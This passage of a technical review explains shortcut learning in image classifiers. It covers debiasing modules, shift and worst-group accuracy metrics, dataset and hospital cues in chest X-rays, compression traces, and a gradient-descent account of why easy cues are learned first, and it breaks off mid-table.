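# Shortcut features in neural networks and the debiasing layers meant to remove them

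## Shortcuts, domains and how debiasing is measured

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a neural network to solve its training task using a cue that happens to accompany the right answer, rather than what makes the answer right. Such a network scores well on data that resemble its training data and fails when the cue no longer accompanies the right answer. Many proposed remedies add a *debiasing module*, which is a layer, branch or loss term meant to make the features or the classifier rely less on the cue. Establishing whether a module has worked is harder than it looks, because the accuracy figure people usually quote barely reflects these failures.

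### Frogs, swamps and the basic terms

*Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a network that has to tell frogs from birds, where the frog pictures mostly show swamps and the bird pictures mostly show sky. The frog's shape and skin are the *signal*, the part of the input that makes the label correct wherever the picture comes from. The swamp is a *spurious cue*. It predicts the label "frog" in the training data, but a frog in a desert is still a frog. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that uses the cue instead of the signal, such as labelling a picture "frog" because it shows a swamp.

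Two surveys of the field define spurious correlations differently. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, define them through an attribute that is "non-predictive" of the label. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, object that this leaves out cues that match the label perfectly, and they define spuriousness by what is relevant to the task. Their definition seems better, since a perfect cue is the worst case. If every frog in the training data sits in a swamp, nothing in that data separates the frog rule from the swamp rule. Under their definition, the same property can be a spurious cue in one task and the signal in another, as the swamp would be if the task were to classify habitats instead of frogs.

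A classifier network has two parts. An encoder $f$ turns the input $x$ into a vector of numbers $f(x)$, the *representation* or *features*, and a final classifier $c$, often a single linear layer, turns that vector into a score for each label. *Ordinary training*, whose technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts both parts to lower the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

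$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(c(f(x_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label and $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong or uncertain answers. The formula has no separate term for the background. If the background alone is enough to predict the label of nearly every training example, a network can bring the average close to its minimum without learning anything about frogs.

Readers who go to the literature will meet the same problem under other names. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that the people who write about shortcut learning, simplicity bias, distributionally robust optimisation and the "Clever Hans effect" mostly cite their own circle. (Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic and in fact read the body language of the humans around him.)

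### Three ways to test

A *domain* is a source of data with its own conditions, such as one hospital, one camera or one dataset. What a test shows about a shortcut depends on how the test data differ from the training data. Bahng and colleagues distinguish three situations, in which $S$ denotes the signal, $B$ the cue and $Y$ the label.

In the first case, training and test data have the same distribution: $p_{\text{train}}(S,B,Y)=p_{\text{test}}(S,B,Y)$. Splitting one dataset at random produces this case. The test frogs also sit in swamps, so the shortcut still works and the test cannot detect it.

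In the second, the test data come from a new domain, where the cue has a different distribution ($p_{\text{train}}(B)\neq p_{\text{test}}(B)$). Typically, the cue takes values that were absent from the training data. For example, if all training pictures show wilderness and all test pictures show indoor scenes, detecting swamps does not help the network recognize a frog in a kitchen.

The third situation, which they call cross-bias, keeps the cue values and their frequencies but changes the link between cue and label, so $p_{\text{train}}(B,Y)\neq p_{\text{test}}(B,Y)$ while $p_{\text{train}}(B)=p_{\text{test}}(B)$. Frogs now appear against the sky and birds in swamps. Every background appeared in training, but using it to predict the label now always gives the wrong answer.

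The equal frequencies in the third case are a stipulation to keep it apart from the second, and real data do not oblige. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, measure the two kinds of change separately, under the names diversity shift (new values) and correlation shift (changed link). For a cue with a few distinct values $b$, with $p$ for the training data and $q$ for the test data, their formulas become

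$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\sum_{b\ \text{in one set only}}|p(b)-q(b)|$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\sum_{b\ \text{in both sets}}\sqrt{p(b)\,q(b)}\;\sum_{y}|p(y\mid b)-q(y\mid b)|$$

Diversity shift ($D_{\text{div}}$) and correlation shift ($D_{\text{cor}}$) both range from 0 to 1. For example, half the training pictures might have swamp backgrounds and half sky backgrounds, with the background matching the label 98% of the time. If the test set has the same backgrounds assigned at random, then $D_{\text{div}}=0$ and $D_{\text{cor}}=0.48$. If half of the test pictures instead have a desert background, diversity shift rises to 0.25 and correlation shift falls to 0.34, so the test set has a good deal of both.

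Nobody can list the cue values in real images, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell the training set from the test set and estimate diversity shift and correlation shift from its features. Most research datasets showed mainly one of the two shifts. The team also found an appreciable correlation shift in ImageNet-V2, a variant of the ImageNet photo collection that looks just like the original.

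Medical data show both kinds of shift at once. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023) point out in *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* that skin-lesion photographs from a new clinic bring different skin tones (new values) and different habits about including rulers and ink marks (a changed link). The two effects do not simply add up. In some experiments, the researchers put a coloured square in each training image as an artificial cue. Models could rely on the square less when the objects came from an unfamiliar source, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Passing one kind of test may therefore tell us little about how a module would do on the other.

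### One table, three accuracies

To see a shortcut in the numbers, one has to break the data up. A *group* is the set of all examples that share one label and one value of the cue. *Cue-aligned* examples are those where the cue points to the right label; in *cue-conflicting* examples, usually rare, it points to a wrong one. Take 1,000 pictures, half frogs and half birds, with a background that agrees with the label 98% of the time, and a model that looks at nothing but the background:

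| Group | Pictures | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog in swamp (aligned) | 490 | 490 | 100% |
| Frog against sky (conflicting) | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Bird in swamp (conflicting) | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Bird against sky (aligned) | 490 | 490 | 100% |

The model gets 980 of the 1,000 pictures right, an average accuracy of 98%. *Average group accuracy*, the plain mean of the four group accuracies whatever their sizes, is 50%, which is what a coin would score. *Worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is 0%. In symbols, with $G$ for the set of groups and $\text{Acc}_g$ for the accuracy on group $g$:

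$$\text{Acc}_{\text{group mean}}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\text{Acc}_g,\qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{worst}}=\min_{g\in G}\text{Acc}_g$$

A second model that judges by the animal and is right 95% of the time in every group scores 95% on all three measures. Choosing by overall average would still select the background-only model, which has learned nothing about frogs. If a debiasing module takes the background-only model from 0 to 6 correct answers in each conflicting group without lowering accuracy elsewhere, worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 60%, while the overall average rises only from 98% to 99.2%.

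Splitting the data by background alone would not have exposed the shortcut, because the background-only model scores 98% on both swamp and sky pictures. Whether that model counts as biased depends on which of two meanings of "bias" is used. In *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 415 papers and found the word used both for uneven performance across the values of an attribute and for predictions that depend on the attribute, often with one as the motivation for work on the other. The background-only model is as biased as a model can be in the second sense, but has no bias in the first when performance is measured by accuracy. Their formal definition of the first sense allows any performance measure, and a finer one would expose the problem, since the model finds 100% of the frogs in swamps and none of those against the sky.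 For shortcuts, debiasing means reducing how much predictions depend on the attribute.

Worst-group accuracy measures the encoder and classifier together. To learn what the features contain, researchers freeze them and train a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the background, from the features alone. The two measurements can disagree. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on an earlier finding that a network's classifier may rely on the shortcut even when its frozen features contain enough of the signal to do the task properly.

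### The standard datasets

Four datasets recur in the experiments on debiasing.

- **Biased MNIST** consists of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Each digit has its own colour, which Bahng and colleagues apply with a probability between 0.99 and 0.999 in training and at random in the "unbiased" test.
- **Waterbirds** consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with 95% of the training waterbirds on water; the task is to separate waterbirds from landbirds.
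- **CelebA** is a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, where the label is blond or not blond and the cue is gender.
- **Camelyon17** contains microscope images of tissue from five medical centres, one of which serves as the test domain because its images look most unlike the rest.

Ye and colleagues found mostly diversity shift in Camelyon17 and mostly correlation shift in a modified CelebA, so results on the two datasets measure performance under different kinds of shift.

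The conflicting groups are very small. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports that only 56 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training pictures show a waterbird on land, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 CelebA training faces are blond men. CelebA also differs from the frog table in that most faces of both genders are not blond. About a quarter of the women are blond, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everybody, which is right 85% of the time. A model therefore can't separate the classes by gender alone the way it can by background, and gender is mostly useful as evidence that a man is not blond.

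As expected, ordinary training is much less accurate on the worst group than on average in both datasets. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), it reached 98.1% average accuracy on Waterbirds, with a group mean of 88.1% and a worst-group accuracy of 70.7%. On CelebA, the corresponding figures were 95.3%, 81.2% and 44.9%.

Average accuracy is calculated differently for Waterbirds and Biased MNIST. In the Waterbirds test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, unlike in training. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), which introduced the benchmark, therefore weights each group's test accuracy by its share of the skewed training set, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still does the same. A raw average over the test images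 would usually be lower. In Biased MNIST, every pairing of digit and colour has equally many test images, so the "unbiased accuracy" is the average of the group accuracies.

Worst-group accuracy also has problems. The CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men, so a single picture changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point; in the frog table, it would be ten points. Developers also need conflicting examples to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The Waterbirds validation set is deliberately more balanced than the training set, but a hospital with a few hundred scans does not have that option. When Delzer and Bender let the validation data be as skewed as the training data, the choice of models and settings became unreliable. Accuracy can also fall when the makeup of a group changes. The 2025 paper on ambiguity sets altered the mix of species inside a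 minority group of Waterbirds, and most of the methods it compared lost a noticeable amount of worst-group accuracy, although the labels and backgrounds stayed the same.

### Where a module can act

Most debiasing methods are changes to one or more places in the training formula. A general version is

$$\sum_{i} w_i\,\ell\big(c(P f(x_i)),\,y_i\big)+\lambda R$$

where ordinary training has equal weights $w_i$, no operation $P$ on the features and no penalty $R$.

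The simplest change is to the *data weights* $w_i$. In the frog table, counting each conflicting picture 49 times gives all four groups the same total weight. A method can also change the *features*, either with a penalty $R$ (of strength $\lambda$) that grows when they carry the cue, or with an inserted layer $P$ that removes the cue before the features reach the classifier. An *added branch* is another network trained alongside the main one. It is often a *bias-only model*, built or trained so that it can use little besides the spurious cue, and the main network is trained to differ from it. Finally, a method can retrain only the *final classifier* $c$ and leave the encoder unchanged.

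Many recent methods combine these. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) calls its addition a debiasing module. One branch learns the class and the other learns the cue, and a projection between them is used to suppress the cue while keeping the information that identifies the class. The method in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* rescales the features, more often samples examples that likely conflict with the cue, and then retrains only the classifier.

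The methods also differ in how much someone has to know beforehand. Weighting by group requires a cue label for every picture it weights, and Delzer and Bender count this dependence on group labels among the main obstacles to practical use. A bias-only model requires knowing only what sort of cue to expect, such as colour or texture.

Debiasing is occasionally called *rebiasing*. The term is not established, and it resembles the name of a specific method, ReBias, in which Bahng and colleagues train features to be independent of a deliberately biased model, which they describe as "removing bias with bias". "Rebiasing" is arguably more accurate than "debiasing" if it means changing which cues a representation favours. A network that no longer uses the swamp must use another cue, and the next easiest may be the camera's compression. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which suppressing one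 shortcut made a network rely more heavily on another.

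## How datasets come to contain cues that predict the label

A swamp background predicts frogs because frogs live in swamps, but most spurious cues come from the equipment, labelling habits and file formats behind a dataset. A cue becomes useful in training when some circumstance of collection leaves a trace in the images and the mix of labels varies with that circumstance. For example, a hospital's scanner may leave a trace in every X-ray, but the trace helps predict disease only if that hospital's patients are sicker or healthier than the others in the dataset.

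### From the world to the file

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, identified four sources of bias in photo datasets. Collectors favour certain kinds of picture, such as street scenes or whatever a keyword search returns (selection bias). Photographers tend to shoot the same object in similar ways (capture bias), and *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) also attributes this bias to the camera itself. Annotators disagree about categories, so one writes "grass" where another writes "lawn" (label bias). Finally, the pictures without the object may not represent the full range of scenes without it (negative set bias). If all of a dataset's pictures without cars are indoor scenes, a model can pick out the pictures with cars by detecting a road. When Torralba and Efros tested car and person detectors against negative pictures pooled from six datasets, performance dropped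 by about 20% for three of the six.

Medical images also contain cues left by treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show a drain. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists drains among the known medical shortcuts, along with surgeons' ink marks on skin, left–right markers on X-rays and the make of the scanner. A drain may predict the label in every hospital, so a model's reliance on drains is hard to detect by testing it at another hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, point out that such a model would still fail in an emergency department, where patients with an undiagnosed collapsed lung have no drain yet.

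Datasets can contain cues that people cannot see. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes a 2021 experiment in which researchers cut a 20×20-pixel square of blank background from every photograph in Yale Faces B, a face recognition dataset. A network trained only on these squares identified the right person about 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.57% for guessing. Squares from Kvasir, a collection of endoscopy images, gave 30.75%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The squares look empty to a human, so the network must have picked up something about how each picture was taken or stored.

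### Telling datasets apart

*Dataset classification* tests whether a source leaves a trace in its images by having a model name the dataset each image came from. Torralba and Efros started this as a game called "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple linear classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets, and the best version was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Differences remained even when the images were cropped to show only cars. On cropped cars from five datasets, the classifier scored 61%, against 20% for guessing, helped by the many side views in Caltech-101 and racing cars in ImageNet.

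These differences also worsen ordinary recognition. Car classifiers had a mean average precision (a measure of how well they rank pictures with cars above the rest) of 53.4% on the dataset they were trained on and 27.5% on the others.

Researchers then spent a decade building larger and more varied collections. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) used three of them to repeat the game of guessing which dataset an image came from. YFCC comes from the photo site Flickr, while CC and DataComp pair images from the wider web with text. After training on a million images from each, a network identified the source of 84.7% of new images correctly, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images without a time limit, averaged 45.4%.

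The network had not memorised its training images. When Liu and He drew three fake datasets at random from YFCC and trained a network to tell them apart, its accuracy on new images stayed at chance. To test whether low-level traces, such as those left by compression, might explain the original result, they retrained the network on blurred, noisy or shrunken images. Accuracy was still 78.1% with the stronger blur and 68.4% at a resolution of 32×32 pixels, so they concluded that the network used more than low-level traces.

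Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, looked for other cues a classifier might use to identify which dataset an image came from. They reduced every image to one kind of information and trained a new classifier on what was left. A classifier trained on the original images, for less time than Liu and He's, reached 82.0% accuracy.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
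|---|---|
| Map of object types, pixel by pixel | 69.8% |
| Boxes with object names | 61.9% |
| One-sentence caption, no image | 63.8% |
| Object outlines (two methods) | 71.0% and 73.2% |
| Estimated depth | 73.1% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour only | 48.5% |
| Fine detail only (high frequencies) | 79.2% |
| Coarse structure only (low frequencies) | 70.4% |

Almost every kind of information identifies the source dataset to some extent. Average colour helps because YFCC's pictures are darker. A classifier that reads only captions does nearly twice as well as chance, and since captions have no compression artefacts, this is the strongest evidence that the datasets show different things.

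In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue that the high scores mostly reflect image resolution. The three datasets contain images of different original sizes, and resizing them to a common size leaves traces that blur and noise do not erase. They gave trained dataset classifiers 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures at 100×100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. Depending on the network, the classifiers assigned 75% to 83% of the textures to DataComp. At 640×640 pixels, a size common in CC, they assigned about half to CC. Resizing all images in two steps, first to 112×112 and then up to 224×224, cut accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%.

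As an alternative measure, Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped images by the similarity of their features in DINOv2, a network trained without labels, and checked whether the groups matched the datasets. The best match was 46.95% accurate, much closer to chance than to the supervised scores. They conclude that the datasets differ in content far less than earlier work suggested.

The texture test result is hard to explain without resolution, but the clustering score probably underestimates the differences in content. Clustering splits images along the largest differences in their features, such as people versus landscapes, and can miss a smaller difference that a trained classifier would find. The captions gave 63.8% accuracy, so content alone seems to get a classifier to 60–70% accuracy, and processing traces seem to account for much of the rest.

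### Pneumonia and the hospital

A dataset's signature becomes a shortcut when researchers pool sources with different proportions of labels. Zech and colleagues, for example, combined chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and kept those from an Indiana hospital network as an outside test. In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2% of X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's rate was higher partly because most of its images came from portable machines used for inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and partly because its labelling software counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

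The researchers measured performance by *AUC*, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from both, but only 0.815 on those from Indiana. It scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH. Networks trained at just one of the hospitals had done about as well on their own patients (0.802 and 0.750). The high joint score therefore came mostly from comparing patients of one hospital with patients of the other. Knowing the hospital helps greatly with that comparison, because about 91% of the positive X-rays were from Mount Sinai and 80% of the negative ones were from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

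A separate network identified the source hospital for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right were strong clues, but removing them would not have hidden the hospital. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. Another network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and one manufacturer's files were stored with inverted colours. Their pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% and 32.8%, so even a dataset from one hospital can contain cues that predict the label.

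Zech and colleagues tested whether networks use a patient's hospital to predict pneumonia. They assembled five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the cohorts differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
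| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the networks did on X-rays from the hospitals they were trained on. On X-rays from Indiana, networks trained on any of the four unbalanced cohorts did worse than those trained on the balanced one. The Indiana figures are rough, with margins of error close to 0.1 either way, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The gap between performance on the training hospitals and in Indiana is still clear for all four unbalanced cohorts, and there is no gap for the balanced one.

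The problem also appears in newer medical models. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined MedCLIP, a network trained on X-rays and medical text. They froze its image encoder and trained probes at 17 depths to detect collapsed lungs in the same NIH collection. The final probe had an AUC of 0.840 on patients with drains and 0.812 on those without. An older network had a much larger gap, 0.940 against 0.770. The probes' confidence for patients with and without drains diverged only in the late layers, where an earlier experiment had found that networks pick up small, localised artificial cues.

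This evidence is suggestive at best. If all the patients in a group have drains, the drain cannot help rank them, so a higher AUC might only mean that their collapsed lungs are easier to see. The drain labels were also unreliable. The team inspected five images marked "no drain" and found a drain in three of them.

### Compression and camera settings

Some cues are harder to see than hospital markers. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that general-purpose image networks also register how a photo was compressed and what camera took it, and that this affects which images they treat as similar. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) traced this sensitivity to links between such properties and the labels or captions used in training.

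They measured the links by *Cramér's V*, which is 0 when two categorical variables are independent and 1 when they are as strongly associated as possible. It starts from a table of counts, with $r$ rows for classes and $k$ columns for settings:

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,\min(r-1,\,k-1)}},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{i,j}\frac{(O_{ij}-E_{ij})^2}{E_{ij}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $O_{ij}$ is the observed count in a cell, and $E_{ij}$ is the count expected if class and setting were unrelated. In the earlier table of 1,000 frogs and birds, each cell has an expected count of 250 and an observed count of either 490 or 10, so $V=0.96$.

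JPEG compression settings are only weakly linked to classes in both datasets the team examined. The team found $V=0.047$ in ImageNet-1k, the usual version of ImageNet, and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Chance alone would produce a value near 0.03 in ImageNet-1k, given its 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million images. Networks trained on ImageNet-21k were consistently more sensitive to image settings than those trained on ImageNet-1k, but the two collections differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot establish the cause.

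The researchers therefore created the link themselves. They defined 22 compression settings (11 quality levels, each with two ways of storing colour) and randomly assigned one to each ImageNet class. Each training image then received its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random one otherwise, which makes $V$ roughly equal to $p$. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on each version and took three measurements:

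- **Metadata prediction** is the accuracy of a linear probe that reads the compression setting, or another setting, from the frozen features.
- **Semantic accuracy** is how often the most similar reference images, judged by the features, give the correct class.
- **Interference** is the change in semantic accuracy when compression helps or misleads. In one condition, a test image shares its setting with reference images of its own class, and all other classes have a different one. In the other condition, it shares its setting with the wrong classes. Interference is the absolute difference between the two accuracies.

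For a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, a probe identified the correct one of six compression levels 37.3% of the time (chance is about 17%). Semantic accuracy was 78.2%, and interference from compression was 2.7 percentage points.

With $p=0$, compression was unrelated to class, and the probe could predict the compression setting little better than chance. Metadata prediction and interference both rose as the link between class and setting grew stronger. Semantic accuracy on the original test images barely changed for weak links but fell for strong ones. When the team recompressed the test images with the same link as in training, accuracy rose with $p$. A random split of such a dataset would preserve the link, so the networks that did worst on the original images would have scored highest.

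Tying compression to the class also made the features carry more information about resizing, camera make and aperture, although none of these predicted the class. The networks seem to have become more sensitive to fine pixel-level traces in general. An adversarial layer trained to hide compression also reduced sensitivity to other settings. The main pattern held for two vision transformers, a different type of network, and when the team tied resizing rather than compression to the class.

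Camera settings and content are linked in web data without anyone's intervention. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions in LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, into 6,238 topics. They found, for example, that football photos tend to have longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land. They then built three subsets of 6.4 million images each. The first, a random sample, had $V=0.255$ between topics and combinations of camera make, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity. In the second, they kept only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination, which raised $V$ to 0.396. In the third, they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered it to 0.166.

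They then trained networks to match images with their captions. The stronger link consistently produced more interference, and the weaker one tended to produce less. Semantic accuracy was best with the weakest link and worst with the strongest. Metadata prediction showed no clear pattern across the three subsets.

Using synthetic images does not necessarily avoid the problem. In one experiment, a network trained on images from the generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality compression, still had features that revealed compression and resizing settings about as well as those of a network trained on real photos. Generators may reproduce compression and resizing traces from their own training data.

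### Reading a cue and using it

The LAION result separates two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that the features *encode* a cue, meaning that a probe can read it from them. The other is that the prediction *uses* the cue, meaning that the output would change if the cue changed and the signal stayed the same.

Suppose a network represents each picture by two numbers. The first, $s$, is $+1$ for a frog and $-1$ for a bird; the second, $b$, is $+1$ for a swamp and $-1$ for sky. The final classifier outputs "frog" if $w_1 s+w_2 b$ is positive. With weights $(w_1,w_2)=(1,0)$, the output never depends on the background. With weights $(1,2)$, a frog against the sky scores $1-2=-1$ and is misclassified as a bird. A probe on the features can read the background perfectly in both cases, because the features are the same.

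*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) found that the features of disease classifiers contain a good deal of information about patients' age, race and sex. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) warned that finding such information in the last layer before the output does not show that the prediction uses it. In Liu and He's experiments, a probe identified the source dataset with 76.2% accuracy from the features of a network trained without labels, only on ImageNet, and never to tell those datasets apart.

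Encoding a cue and using it are still related, because preserving a helpful cue can reduce training error. In the compression experiments, every network Stojnić and colleagues examined layer by layer could already identify the compression setting accurately after the second of its five blocks. That ability declined in the deeper blocks of a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, but kept improving in one trained with a strong link between compression and label. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) reported a similar pattern for patient attributes. Networks trained on biased data encoded an attribute more strongly the easier it was to read from the images, but networks trained on unbiased data showed no significant relationship.

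Measuring whether a classifier uses a cue requires testing how its predictions change with the cue. *DDxBasis* (2026) does this for X-rays by comparing two AUCs. The first measures how well the classifier ranks sick patients from the group where the disease is common above healthy patients from the group where it is rare, so the cue helps. The second reverses the groups, so the cue misleads. The difference was 0.225 for the position from which the X-ray was taken, which indicates substantial reliance. For film rotation, which leaves black corners in the image, it was 0.046, below the threshold of 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance. When they filled in the corners, the difference stayed about the same, at 0.051, so the classifier was not using the corners, and the small remaining difference had to come from something else in those images.

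## Why gradient descent learns the easy cue first

A network can rely on a cue that is right 95% of the time even when the signal is right every time. Much of the reason is *gradient descent*, the procedure used to train almost all neural networks. It calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses a small random batch of examples for each step. Networks trained this way tend to learn simple rules even when a more complicated rule would be more accurate, which is called *simplicity bias*.

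### One easy rule against 49 perfect ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured simplicity by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy. In one experiment, every example was a list of 50 numbers. The best rule for the first number was a single cut at zero, which gave the right label about 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 numbers determined the label perfectly, but the two classes alternated in seven bands along the number line, so a rule using any one of them needed six cuts.

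The team trained six small networks of different sizes. Their test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, about as high as a network can get using only the first number. Shuffling the first number among the examples reduced accuracy to 50%, while the other 49 numbers did not affect the predictions. The networks could learn the harder rules, since they reached 100% when the team removed the first number from the data. Accuracy on the training examples was 98.4% to 99.9%, higher than the first number alone allows, so the networks had apparently memorised many of its exceptions instead of learning one of the perfect rules. An extensive search over training settings did not help.

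*Sometimes less is more* (2026) points out that researchers do not agree on what makes a property simple. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues avoided the word "simple" and distinguished two quantities. *Predictivity* is the share of examples in which a property points to the right label, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract the property from the input. They generated data in which the signal had a predictivity of 90% and the cue 85%, but the cue's numbers were 64 times larger. Networks relied on the cue more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks.

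In images, larger features can be more available. When Hermann and colleagues drew a coloured circle and a coloured square in each picture, a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of the ResNet-50) favoured the larger shape even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. On Waterbirds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made networks better at recognising birds on mismatched backgrounds. Backgrounds usually cover more pixels than the animal does, which may be part of why they are such common shortcuts.

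Availability is a circular explanation if the only evidence that a cue is available is that networks overuse it. A proper explanation has to derive the network's preference for the cue from the training procedure.

### A cue of one bit and a signal of two

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, did this for a small artificial problem. Each example is a list of $d$ values, $x_1,\dots,x_d$, each either $+1$ or $-1$. The label is

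$$y=-x_1x_2,$$

which is $+1$ if the first two values differ and $-1$ if they match. This is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of two bits, and it is the signal. The cue is the third value. It equals the label with probability $1-\lambda$ and is the opposite with probability $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is the share of cue-conflicting examples. The table of frogs and birds had $\lambda=0.02$. The other $d-3$ values are coin flips.

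The cue $x_3$ is easier to learn because it is informative by itself. The bits $x_1$ and $x_2$ each agree with the label exactly half the time, so only their combination is informative.

The network has two layers and $p$ neurons:

$$f(x)=\frac1p\sum_{j=1}^{p}a_j\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x)$$

Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the input values, outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise (a "ReLU"), and passes the result on with an output weight $a_j$. The network predicts $+1$ if $f(x)$ is positive. Training starts from small random weights, adjusts both layers and draws fresh examples for every batch. It minimises the *logistic loss*, which up to a constant factor is

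$$\ell=\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right),\qquad m=y\,f(x).$$

The *margin* $m$ is positive when the prediction is right, and grows with the network's confidence.

### Three phases of training

A neuron helps when its weight on the cue $x_3=\pm1$ has the same sign as its output weight. At random initialization, the signs differ in about half the neurons. In the first phase, training flips the cue weights of these neurons to the correct sign. This takes a number of steps proportional to $\sqrt{\log d/d}$, so the phase is very short when $d$ is large.

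Once the signs match, a larger cue weight makes the output weight grow, and a larger output weight makes the cue weight grow. With $\theta$ for the size of the initial weights and $\eta$ for the learning rate (the size of each step), the cue weight $w_{\text{cue}}$ grows per step by roughly

$$\eta\,\big(|w_{\text{cue}}|+\theta\big),$$

so it grows exponentially, like a debt with compound interest. The signal weights can compound at a similar rate, but the extra amount they receive per step is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. A neuron gets useful information about $x_1$ and $x_2$ only from examples where these two values decide whether it switches on. In all other examples, the pushes on their weights cancel out, because neither value predicts the label alone. With many random values also feeding into the neuron, the first two rarely decide the matter. By the end of this phase, the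 network's prediction is simply $x_3$ on almost every example.

In the third phase, which takes up most of the training, the loss itself holds the signal back. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the margin has size $1/(1+e^{m})$. It is close to 1 for an example that the network gets badly wrong, and close to 0 for one it gets right with confidence. A network that uses only the cue has a margin of $m$ on aligned examples and $-m$ on conflicting ones. For 1,000 examples, 20 of them conflicting, the gradients work out as follows:

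| Margin $m$ | Gradient per aligned example | Gradient per conflicting example | Total push towards the signal | Net push towards the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 500 | 480 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 278 | 249 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 134 | 99 |
| 3.89 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 39 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 26 | −13 |

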